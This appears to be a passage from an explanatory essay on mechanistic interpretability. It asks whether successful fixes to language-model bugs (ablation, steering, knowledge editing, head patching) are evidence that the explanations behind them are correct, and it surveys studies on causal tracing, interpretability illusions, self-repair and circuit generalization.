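A simpler intervention did nearly as well. The team replaced only the first token in the wrong language with the fine-tuned model's choice and let the original model continue, which raised accuracy on the same 14 languages to about 71%. As with the math errors, finding and correcting the decisive token produced a large gain on its own. The result also fits the explanation, since a model that fails only at conversion should be able to continue once it has the right first word.

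The edit's side effects were small on average but larger in some languages. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9%. Accuracy rose by six points in Turkish but fell by nine in Vietnamese and seven in Russian. The Russian score fell to 30%, no better than guessing among the three answers. Fine-tuning also had side effects. In several of the paper's examples, the fine-tuned multilingual model added stray web formatting that the edited model avoided.

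The comparison doesn't include prompting. The obvious prompt to try first would be an instruction to answer in Korean, although according to the paper, models can make this error even when the user names the language.

### Prompting

Prompting is hard to beat when the goal is to make a model do something it can already do. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods get two sizes of Gemma-2 to include a given concept in their answers, for example by mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge while answering an unrelated question. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each model.

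Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the question and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a method can't do well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly.

| Method | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
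| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| Steering vector trained on examples | 0.543 |
| Steering vector from the difference between averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Prompting beat the steering methods even though they got more tuning. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths and kept the best, while for prompting a language model just wrote a prompt. Prompting's lead also grew with model size, as its score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while LoRA's fell from 0.64 to 0.59.

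The result for sparse autoencoders was partly due to a poor choice of features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to topics using the tags people put on their online forum posts, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Steering with these features came close to LoRA's published score but remained below prompting. However, LoRA's score came from the old topics, and the new ones were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier topics don't fully explain why steering nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for the concept alone. Even so, they describe feature steering as controlled damage and consider it more useful for research than for products.

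These tests probably overstate how well prompting repairs bugs. Developers train models to follow instructions such as "mention baseball", but bugs are often failures that persist after the user has asked for the right thing.

An exploratory experiment from August 2026 is closer to bug repair, although its flaw was trained in. It used a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The fix was to run the original model on the same question and copy the outputs of 17 of its attention heads into the fine-tuned model. A language model then rated the answers to 36 held-out medical questions without being told which method had produced each answer.

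| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Bad model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads pasted from the clean model | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Few-shot: three safe answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed from the internal state | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Prompt asking for safe advice | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Pasting the heads almost restored the clean model's behavior, but three examples in a prompt did surprisingly well for so little work. With only 36 questions, the difference between 27 and 23 safe answers could easily be chance, but a gap as large as the one between one and nine unsafe answers would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The two prompts also produced very different results, so a comparison with only one of them could have favored either method.

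On multiple-choice questions, pasting the heads moved the model 8.0 logits towards the safe answer, compared with 1.5 for 17 randomly chosen components. But the heads came from a search that kept whatever improved the answers, without any account of what the heads do. With a new search and a change to one of its settings, the same method also worked on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with the same flaw. Safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean model.

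When a bug comes from ordinary training, there is usually no clean version of the model to copy from. This flaw may also have been unusually easy to remove, because the bad model consists of the clean model's frozen weights plus a small addition, so the components that produce safe answers were all still there. A model that never learned to answer correctly has no such components to restore.

### Useful fixes and true explanations

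A correct explanation can lead to a weak fix. Even if the explanation of head B is right, removing the head ruins the model's answers to questions about famous cities. Fine-tuning on 200 corrected prompts might fix more errors and introduce fewer new ones, because training can adjust many components slightly and keep head B for the questions that depend on it. Fine-tuning would then be the better fix, but that wouldn't be evidence against the explanation.

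A strong fix can also work without any explanation, as the automated researchers' methods and the few-shot prompt show. So whether a fix beats LoRA should change our confidence in its explanation only slightly. Suppose a fix has a 50% chance of beating LoRA if its explanation is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong, since a small change to the model may win by causing less damage. By Bayes' rule, a win raises the probability that the explanation is right from 0.30 to about 0.35, and a loss lowers it to about 0.26. These numbers are illustrative, but the two chances would have to be much further apart for the result to change our confidence much.

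Comparing the fix with changes to random weights, or to weights chosen using a rival explanation, tells us more about whether the explanation is right, because the explanation directly predicts the result. Orgad and colleagues advise comparing interventions with prompting and fine-tuning, which makes more sense as a test of usefulness. The clinical steering results are also best read as a test of usefulness, since nobody had proposed an explanation to test.

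Fine-tuning can even provide evidence for the explanation. If head B causes the errors, fine-tuning that removes them may well work by weakening head B or strengthening whatever opposes it. Researchers can check this by comparing the model before and after training. Nie and colleagues found that most of the neurons that mattered for answers in the wrong language became much less important after multilingual fine-tuning, as their explanation would suggest. This result would have been stronger evidence if they had predicted it and had not also used the drop in importance to choose which neurons to switch off.

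### When examples are few

A proponent of mechanism-based fixes could object that these comparisons unfairly favor fine-tuning. With hundreds of corrected examples that resemble the test questions, fine-tuning can fix the error without anyone identifying its cause. An explanation should be most valuable when there are few examples, or when the test includes related errors that no example covers. For instance, fine-tuning on five corrected prompts about Australia's capital is unlikely to change the model's answer about the largest city in Brazil, but a fix based on the explanation of head B should change it.

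This is a good argument, but there is little evidence for it. In Llama 2-7B, *LoFiT* did better than LoRA on two tasks with 100 training examples or fewer, and about equally well with 300 or more. It also preserved other abilities slightly better. After training on common misconceptions, average accuracy on three unrelated tests was 60.5% with *LoFiT* and 58.8% with LoRA, compared with 60.0% before training. But *LoFiT* trains at least 200 times fewer parameters than LoRA, which could explain both results regardless of which heads it trains. The comparison with few examples doesn't include random heads, so it can't show whether the advantage comes from the choice of heads or from training fewer parameters.

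For unseen related errors, the closest evidence is a comparison of CREME with ROME, another specialized editing method. Each edit started from a single failed question, and CREME improved answers to related questions more than ROME did. But this doesn't show that CREME would beat well-tuned fine-tuning or a few examples in the prompt.

Nobody seems to have run the comparison needed to test this argument. A team could specify a class of related errors in advance, then give the mechanism-based fix, LoRA, random weights and a few-shot prompt the same sets of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 failing examples. If the explanation is right and leads to a workable fix, that fix should repair many of the related errors with few examples, while fine-tuning should need more examples, or more varied ones, to catch up. The number of examples fine-tuning needs would measure the explanation's practical value. If fine-tuning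 caught up after three examples, the explanation could still be true, but it would have saved the team little work.

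## Can a fix generalize when the explanation is wrong?

A fix can work on unseen cases even if the explanation behind it is wrong about which part of the model causes the bug. In one experiment, researchers shifted GPT-2 Small's answers on unfamiliar sentence templates by changing a layer that normally seems to contribute nothing to the task. Researchers can catch some of these fixes by changing the format of the question or by examining the steps before the answer.

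### Where a fact is stored and where editing works

The doubt goes back to 2023, when Hase and colleagues compared where a model stores a fact with where researchers can edit it. They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues had used in designing ROME. It takes three runs:

1. The model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
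2. The researchers add random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001.
3. They repeat the noisy run, but copy in the clean values from a few neighboring layers at one token.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

tracing effect = (restored probability − noisy probability) ÷ (clean probability − noisy probability)

If copying in five layers raised the probability to 0.46, the effect would be about 0.5, which would suggest that those layers carry much of the information about Seattle.

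Meng and colleagues chose layer 6 of GPT-J for their edits because tracing effects were largest in the early layers on average, although the effects for individual facts often peaked elsewhere. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and used ROME to replace it with a false one at nine different layers. If the stored location mattered, edits at layer 6 should have worked best for facts that tracing placed there. Instead, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

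These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But the result also held where there was more variance to explain. The team tried four editing methods on five kinds of edit, shown here for a prompt about where the Autonomous University of Madrid is located.

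| Kind of edit | Goal |
|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing Reversal | Restore the answer the model gives when the name is noisy |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more likely even though the name is noisy |

Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points. This makes sense because Fact Forcing copies the set-up of causal tracing, including the noise. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

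Many earlier studies had tested a location by editing it and checking whether the behavior changed. Hase and colleagues list three questions that a successful edit doesn't answer: whether edits work better where the localization is stronger, whether the same change is impossible elsewhere, and whether the site is the best one to edit. For ROME in GPT-J, the answer to the first two is no. Layer 6 is a good place to edit on average, but how well an edit there works depends little on where tracing locates the particular fact.

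### Why the wrong place can work

Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what other layers have written. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. They find this puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so the layer where information enters should matter.

In the toy model of the Sydney error, suppose a team wrongly blames head C, which has nothing to do with cities, and trains it on corrected prompts until it adds 2 to the logit of the right capital. The margin for Canberra rises from −1 to +1. If the training prompts cover enough countries, head C may learn to supply capitals in general, and the fix will then pass tests on held-out countries and new wordings. The explanation would still be false, because head B caused the errors and still promotes "Sydney"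 as strongly as before.

Unlike removing head B, training head C should leave the answers about best-known cities intact.

### Was the localization at fault?

One reply to Hase and colleagues is that causal tracing is a poor way to find facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives examples in which the result depends on the wording, such as tracing the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 for three phrasings of the same fact. But these are only a few examples, and other localization methods sometimes agree with tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found that gradients and ablation pointed to the same places as tracing in two diffusion language models, which fill in gaps across a text instead of writing from left to right.

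Whether the layers with large tracing effects were good places to edit depended on the model. Across layers, tracing effects and edit success had a correlation of 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other. Hase and colleagues compared facts within a layer instead, so even the 0.98 correlation doesn't show that tracing an individual fact helps with editing it.

Later results on choosing layers are similarly mixed. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that confirmed the 2023 result in more models, and chooses layers by gradients instead. In models that process speech, however, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing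 with the last three layers of Gemma 3. Tracing improved success on the edited cases only from 94.8 to 95.2, but raised the score on a finer-grained test of generalization from 70.9 to 75.0. The last three layers are a weak baseline, though, and they did slightly better on the corresponding test of side effects.

Another reply is that overwriting a fact differs from repairing a faulty computation. GPT-J already completed all 652 facts correctly, so the experiment contained no bug. To make the model answer "Sweden", an edit only has to outweigh "Spain", wherever "Spain" came from. This limits what the experiment shows about bugs, but it doesn't make a successful repair better evidence for an explanation, because a repair can also work by outweighing the fault, as head C does.

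Guo, Syed and colleagues make the most substantial reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024). They argue that methods like causal tracing mostly find the components that turn a fact into an answer, because those affect the output most directly. The components that look up the fact come earlier. An edit to the later components may work for one question format but leave the old fact available to other formats.

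They tested this on three models by changing which sport the models associated with 16 or 64 athletes. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the model's internal state and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those layers. For comparison, they fine-tuned components chosen by tracing, random components, and the whole model.

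The edits were trained on sentences of the form "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of". When the question became multiple choice, only the lookup edits carried over meaningfully, outperforming the other localizations by more than 40% at producing the new answer. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits.

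The advantage nearly disappeared when the team reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf. Perhaps a single rule, such as replacing "basketball" with "golf", works as well late in the model as early.

So a good explanation of the stages improved generalization, at least for edits to individual facts. The result also supports judging explanations by harder tests, since a new question format revealed differences between locations that a test on the original sentence might have missed.

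In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built a test in which they knew which weights stored the data. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, and restricted training on each group of people to its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Existing methods for removing such data seemed to work when judged by the model's answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the data back. When the researchers restricted a simple gradient-based method to the right weights, it erased the data strongly and resisted those attacks. Ordinary training doesn't confine facts to random weights, so knowing the location may help less with natural bugs.

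Even an edit at the right location may damage other knowledge that the model stores together with the target. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and three unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. In models with less entangled representations, unlearning consistently removed the target with less damage to what the model should retain.

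### Pathways the model doesn't normally use

A fix can also work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this for subspace patching in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Subspace patching copies only part of an internal state, such as its value along one direction. Researchers often train that direction so that the patch changes the answer as intended.

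Their smallest example is a network that outputs whatever number x it receives. It has three hidden units:

| Unit | Value | Weight on the output | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 | Varies with the input but affects nothing |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | Could affect the output but never varies |
| 3 | x | 1 | Carries the input to the output |

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in a value from a run on 5, using a direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. Unit 1 differs by 4 between the runs, and unit 2 doesn't differ. The patch splits this difference evenly between the two units, so the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched unit 3, which carries the input to the output. The patch produces this output by using the difference in unit 1, which is disconnected from the output, to activate unit 2, which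 is normally dormant.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off at "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should answer "Mary", and it does so partly by tracking which name came first. They trained one direction to carry this information in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the average preference reversed.

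| What the patch copies | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that later layers can't read, and copying the whole state slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. Makelov and colleagues therefore regard the MLP direction as an illusion and the residual-stream direction as genuine. They found directions like the MLP one even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

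They measured these effects on names, objects, places and sentence templates that they hadn't used in training. The illusory direction's effect on the model's preference therefore generalized, so testing on held-out cases and new templates would not have exposed the illusion.

The same mechanism may explain why ROME works in so many layers. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits by intervening along a single direction, and the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part. This doesn't make ROME a bad editing method, since it's fine for an edit to create a new pathway, but a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer had stored the fact.

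### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that unit 3 in the small network also fails the test, even though everyone agrees that it carries the input. Part of the direction along unit 3 has no effect on the output, because its contributions through units 2 and 3 cancel. Without that part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues conclude that such disconnected parts are a normal part of how networks represent things.

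They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP patch changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that several components normally contribute to the answer, so a component that removes almost half of the model's preference matters. In the factual recall experiments, according to the reply, each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts and probably would not generalize to other pairs.

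The reply shows that removing the disconnected part isn't a reliable test on its own, but it doesn't explain the −8% for the whole MLP. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer could contain two real signals that cancel out, but they think this is unlikely in layer after layer.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) clarifies the disagreement by proving that if we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. By this approximation, patching the rest of GPT-2's MLP would have to have an effect of about −55 percentage points (−8 − 46.7).

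Training for a larger effect tends to find such parts. In a movie-review example, a trained direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input. They recommend comparing against whole-state patching because it involves no training. By that standard, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues trust has a somewhat inflated effect (140.7%, against 123.6% for whole-state patching), so an excess alone doesn't prove that a direction is illusory.

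For a bug, one would compare a trained steering direction with copying the whole state at the same place from a run that works. If the direction repairs far more errors than copying does, the extra repairs are probably due to the training and shouldn't count in favor of the explanation.

### Steering methods with doubtful assumptions

Some popular fixes come from general claims about how transformers work, and those claims can be wrong too. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three such methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies had tested only a handful of models.

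DoLa is based on the assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually across layers, so it favors tokens whose probability grows most between an earlier layer and the last one. It improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, for only two of ten models. Llama 7B rose from 26% to 32% and Pythia 6.9B from 23% to 26%, while five models stayed the same and three got worse. On a second test of factual accuracy, Llama 7B improved again, but Pythia 6.9B lost three points.

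Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to see why. Right and wrong answers both had low probabilities until both rose sharply at the same layer, so an earlier layer was little help in telling them apart. They report this pattern for Llama 7B too. If that's right, DoLa improves Llama 7B for a reason other than the one that inspired it.

The other two methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a single vector. A task vector is an internal state copied from a prompt with examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads, on the assumption that a few heads carry the task. The table shows the share of model-and-task combinations in which each method recovered a given fraction of the model's five-example accuracy. The 11 tasks included antonyms, capitals and translation.

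| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even these results are optimistic, because they use the best layer for each combination. The assumption that a few heads are enough also failed in some cases. For capitals in Mistral-v0.3 7B, the function vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the model's heads.

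A failure in one model refutes the claim that transformers in general work this way, but it doesn't refute an explanation of another model. Someone who had tested only the models where the methods succeed would have had little reason to doubt the general claim.

### Causing the bug on purpose

If a component causes an error, strengthening it should produce the same error on inputs the model previously got right. Hase and colleagues mention an early example in which researchers tested whether certain neurons were responsible for a fact by both suppressing and amplifying them.

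Suppose the toy model correctly names Rabat as the capital of Morocco, although Casablanca is better known. If head B promotes the best-known city, doubling its output should push the answer towards "Casablanca" and leave "Paris" unchanged for France. Doubling the retrained head C would only make the right capitals more likely, so this test distinguishes two fixes that could do equally well on held-out errors.

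The explanation has to predict the particular wrong answer, because almost any serious damage will produce some error. We could test the neurons for Bible verses the same way. If they cause the 9.11 error, strengthening them should make the model choose whichever number would be the later verse more often. If silencing them only reduces distraction, we have no reason to expect that pattern.

### Comparing sites fairly

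A second-site check applies the fix at a different site, which can show that the first site isn't the only one that works. For example, two separate sets of heads both repaired Pythia's handling of parentheses, and random medical concepts did as well as the chosen ones. But an unfair comparison can make the chosen site look more effective than others when it isn't.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) show how a fix can generalize when the explanation is wrong. They started from a known method for making Alpaca-7B more truthful, which uses probes to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and adds a steering vector to each. The chosen heads did far better than 16 random sets of the same size (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is localized in those heads.

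However, the method calculates its vectors from the same activations it uses to choose the heads. If the probe does poorly on a head, that head's vector will tend to be noisy, so the random heads may have done worse because their edits were worse. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set. With these edits, the chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning across all heads, but random sets often did just as well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own, and the probes had not rated any of those five highly.

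Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence about where a behavior is located in the model. That seems right for trained edits, which can add new behavior in many places. Their conclusion doesn't show that the original heads play no part in truthfulness, and it applies less to simpler fixes. Removing a head involves no fitted vector, so removing random heads is a fairer comparison than editing them with fitted vectors.

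### Checking the steps before the answer

An explanation that describes intermediate steps also predicts how a fix should change them. Guo and colleagues checked this with probes. After edits guided by tracing, probes could still read the athletes' original sports from the early layers almost perfectly. After lookup edits, the new sport appeared earlier and more consistently. (Since they had also used probes to choose the lookup layers, the multiple-choice results are more independent evidence.)

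The same check would help with the question about the nationality of C. Auguste Dupin's creator. If CREME repairs the intermediate step, "Poe" should become easier to read in the middle layers before "United States" appears. An edit that only promotes "United States" would leave "Poe" as hard to read as before. A readable signal may have no effect on the answer, so the researchers should then remove "Poe" from those layers in the repaired model and see whether the error comes back, as it should if the explanation is right.

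## What does a fix that works only on narrow cases reveal?

A fix that works only on narrow cases repairs the original cases but few rewordings or related errors. The explanation behind the fix may be wrong, but the fault may also lie in the fix itself or in the team's idea of which errors belong together. To find out which, researchers have to examine the model's internals on the cases the fix didn't repair.

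Suppose a team removes head B, which supposedly makes the model name a country's best-known city instead of its capital. The fix repairs 90 of 100 source cases, such as "The capital of Turkey is", but only 20 of 100 rewordings. That is a generalization ratio of 0.22, close to RESCUE's on the reworded math problems for Qwen. There are six likely reasons:

- Head B fits the template and not the error. It may matter only because every source case begins with "The capital of".
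- Several mechanisms cause the same error, and head B is only one of them.
- Other components compensate when head B disappears.
- The intervention is too weak or too crude to correct the answer.
- The team drew the error class too wide and included errors that only look alike.
- The explanation is false, and removing head B repaired the source cases by accident.

The result should still lower the team's confidence. Say the team gave the explanation a 50% chance of being right. If a right explanation leads to a narrow-only fix 40% of the time, because of problems such as compensation, and a wrong one does so 80% of the time, that chance falls to 33%. (These numbers are illustrative.)

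### A fix that suited its dataset

GPT-2 Small completes "iPhone was developed by" with "Apple". If the prompt first says "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google", the model usually answers "Google". This may not be a bug, since "Redefine" could be an instruction. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, describe the behavior as a competition between recalling a fact and copying the text. They found two attention heads that lower the score of the copied word, and multiplied those heads' attention to that word by five.

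Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues repeated the experiment in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025). The share of factual answers rose from 5% to 46%. With other opening words, it rose to between 31% ("Review") and 50% ("Validate"). But when they sorted the prompts by topic, the model gave the factual answer most of the time in only three of 23 categories. Two of those, cars and computers, made up over half of all the prompts.

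Nearly all the prompts in those two categories ask which company makes a product, and the product's name usually starts with the company's, as in "Honda Aviator". The model may not need to recall the company, because once the heads suppress the false name, it can copy the right one from the prompt. If so, the fix relies on a quirk of the dataset, which the average hid because so many prompts share it.

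However, the heads that mattered most differed slightly between topics, which suggests there may be several mechanisms. Shortening "Honda Aviator" to "Aviator" would help test this. If the fix stopped working on the shortened prompts, it probably depended on the company's name.

### Several causes of one error

Llama-3.2-3B answers 14 when asked how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) traces the error to the MLP in layer 26. In the logit lens, the leading number is 10 before that layer and 14 after it. The table shows the leading number for five wordings of the instruction.

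| Wording | Entering layer 26 | Leaving layer 26 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| "List first" | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "Simple" | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Only the original wording shows the proposed mechanism at work. The last two wordings also lead to a wrong answer, but 8 is already the leading answer before layer 26, so a fix there probably wouldn't change that. Venkatesh writes that the mechanism survives most rewordings, but the table doesn't support this. With only one prompt per wording, we can't tell how common each cause is.

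Some errors may have no main cause. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) found that Llama3-8B does arithmetic with many partial rules, each carried by a few MLP neurons. One neuron promotes the numbers from 150 to 180 when the answer to a subtraction lies in that range. No rule is enough on its own, but several together usually rank the right answer first. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers from 95% by only 29 points on average, because the other rules still contributed.

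The problems the model got wrong had more of these neurons than the ones it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. A fix that strengthens one rule should therefore help only with the problems that rule covers, even if the explanation is correct. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that steering won't be enough and that better arithmetic will require changes to training or architecture.

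A model may use different mechanisms for different versions of a task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the syntax, difficulty or subject matter of four tasks. They traced a circuit for each version and tested whether it reproduced the model's behavior on another version. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither direction for seven. When transfer works in only one direction, whether a fix looks narrow may depend on which cases a team used to develop it.

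A good result on the source cases doesn't rule out several causes either. The same study mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions, where 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the model's behavior. But a single circuit traced from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the circuits traced for each task separately. The 90 repaired source cases could likewise have more than one cause.

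Other studies find that circuits are more stable when prompts are reworded. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), circuits for paraphrased prompts had an average overlap of about 0.80 (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit). Drawing a new random sample of the same data changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did. In *Query Circuits* (2025), each circuit for one question had about 500 connections, and 66 of them appeared in every circuit, however the question was phrased. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* also found that rewording changed a circuit only about as much as a new sample did.

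A change in the circuit after rewording a prompt is evidence of a second cause only if it is larger than the change that new prompts in the old wording produce. The signals between components may change even when the components stay the same, as they often did between languages in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*.

### Compensation

Even if head B causes the error on every reworded prompt, removing it may not help. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how far later parts of a model make up for a missing attention head:

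self-repair = actual change in the logit − change expected from the head's own contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, sometimes exceeding what the head had contributed. So the same fix could work on one wording and fail on another, even though head B causes both errors.

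Perhaps 30% of self-repair comes from the model's final rescaling step. Removing a head tends to shrink the final state, and the rescaling enlarges what remains. This shouldn't bring back a wrong answer by itself, because it multiplies all the logits by about the same factor. Neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output, and stop when the head is gone, are probably a more important source of self-repair for bugs.

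Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works like this. On their account, no backup switches on after the removal, because the opposing components were active all along. They gave four models true and false statements and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the preference for the right verdict. They then moved these neurons' values step by step towards the values for the opposite statement. A backup that switches on should cause a sudden change at some point, but the contributions of later components mostly followed a straight line:

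contribution = baseline + slope × remaining signal in the main neurons

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those worked against the main neurons. The team chose all 81 for their connection with words such as "true" and "false", so these proportions may not be typical. In a second task, three of the ten heads tested didn't follow the line. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, and two tasks are too few to show whether they were right.

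If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a team can use the weights alone to identify components that might compensate for the fix before trying it. The slopes were larger where a component's input weights aligned more closely with the main neurons' output (a rank correlation of 0.73).

Another method is to remove components together. GPT-2 Small has eight known backup heads for a task about names. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing heads one at a time barely distinguished these backups from other heads, with an AUROC of 0.60. When the researchers first removed the three main heads and then measured how much more each remaining head mattered, the AUROC rose to 0.94.

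### Weak and crude interventions

Researchers who remove the same component in different ways can reach opposite conclusions. In a small experiment on Gemma-2-2B, setting one attention head's output to zero reduced the activity of a feature for repeated words by 57%, which suggested that this head drives the feature. Replacing the output with its average increased the activity by 7%, and a different head had the largest effect under this method.

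In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) explain why this happens. Replacing a component's output deletes information, but it can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To limit spoofing, they search for the constant value that disturbs the model least. On the task about names, replacing the typical component's output with this constant had only 11% of the effect of replacing it with zero and 33% of the effect of replacing it with its average. Most of the importance these components appeared to have under the zero and average replacements therefore came from the replacement values.

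The choice also matters for repairs. The table shows how many apples Llama-3.2-3B counted when Venkatesh removed the layer 26 MLP in two ways. The average came from prompts with lists of different words.

| Apples in the list | MLP set to zero | MLP set to its average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 14 | 14 |

Zeroing gives the right count for one length, and averaging gives the right count for three. A team that tried only zeroing on ten apples would still have seen a count of 14 and might have concluded that layer 26 has nothing to do with the error.

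A strong intervention can also look more successful than it is. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence of their prompts into a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), boosting the two heads raised the share of factual answers from 50% to 94%. But this share leaves out prompts that the model answered with neither the fact nor the false claim, which made up 1,403 of the 4,329 prompts after the boost. Across all prompts, the share rose from 50% to 64%.

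### Wide classes and false explanations

Llama-3.2-3B also miscounts a list of ten different words, answering 11. If a team defined the bug as "miscounts lists", this error would seem to be evidence against Venkatesh's explanation, which covers only repeated words.

It isn't always clear whether an error class is too wide or the error has several causes. The answer depends on what the team set out to explain. If the bug is wrong capitals, an explanation that misses a second cause of wrong capitals is incomplete. If the team also included wrong currencies because both involve countries, it should probably have treated the currency errors as a separate bug.

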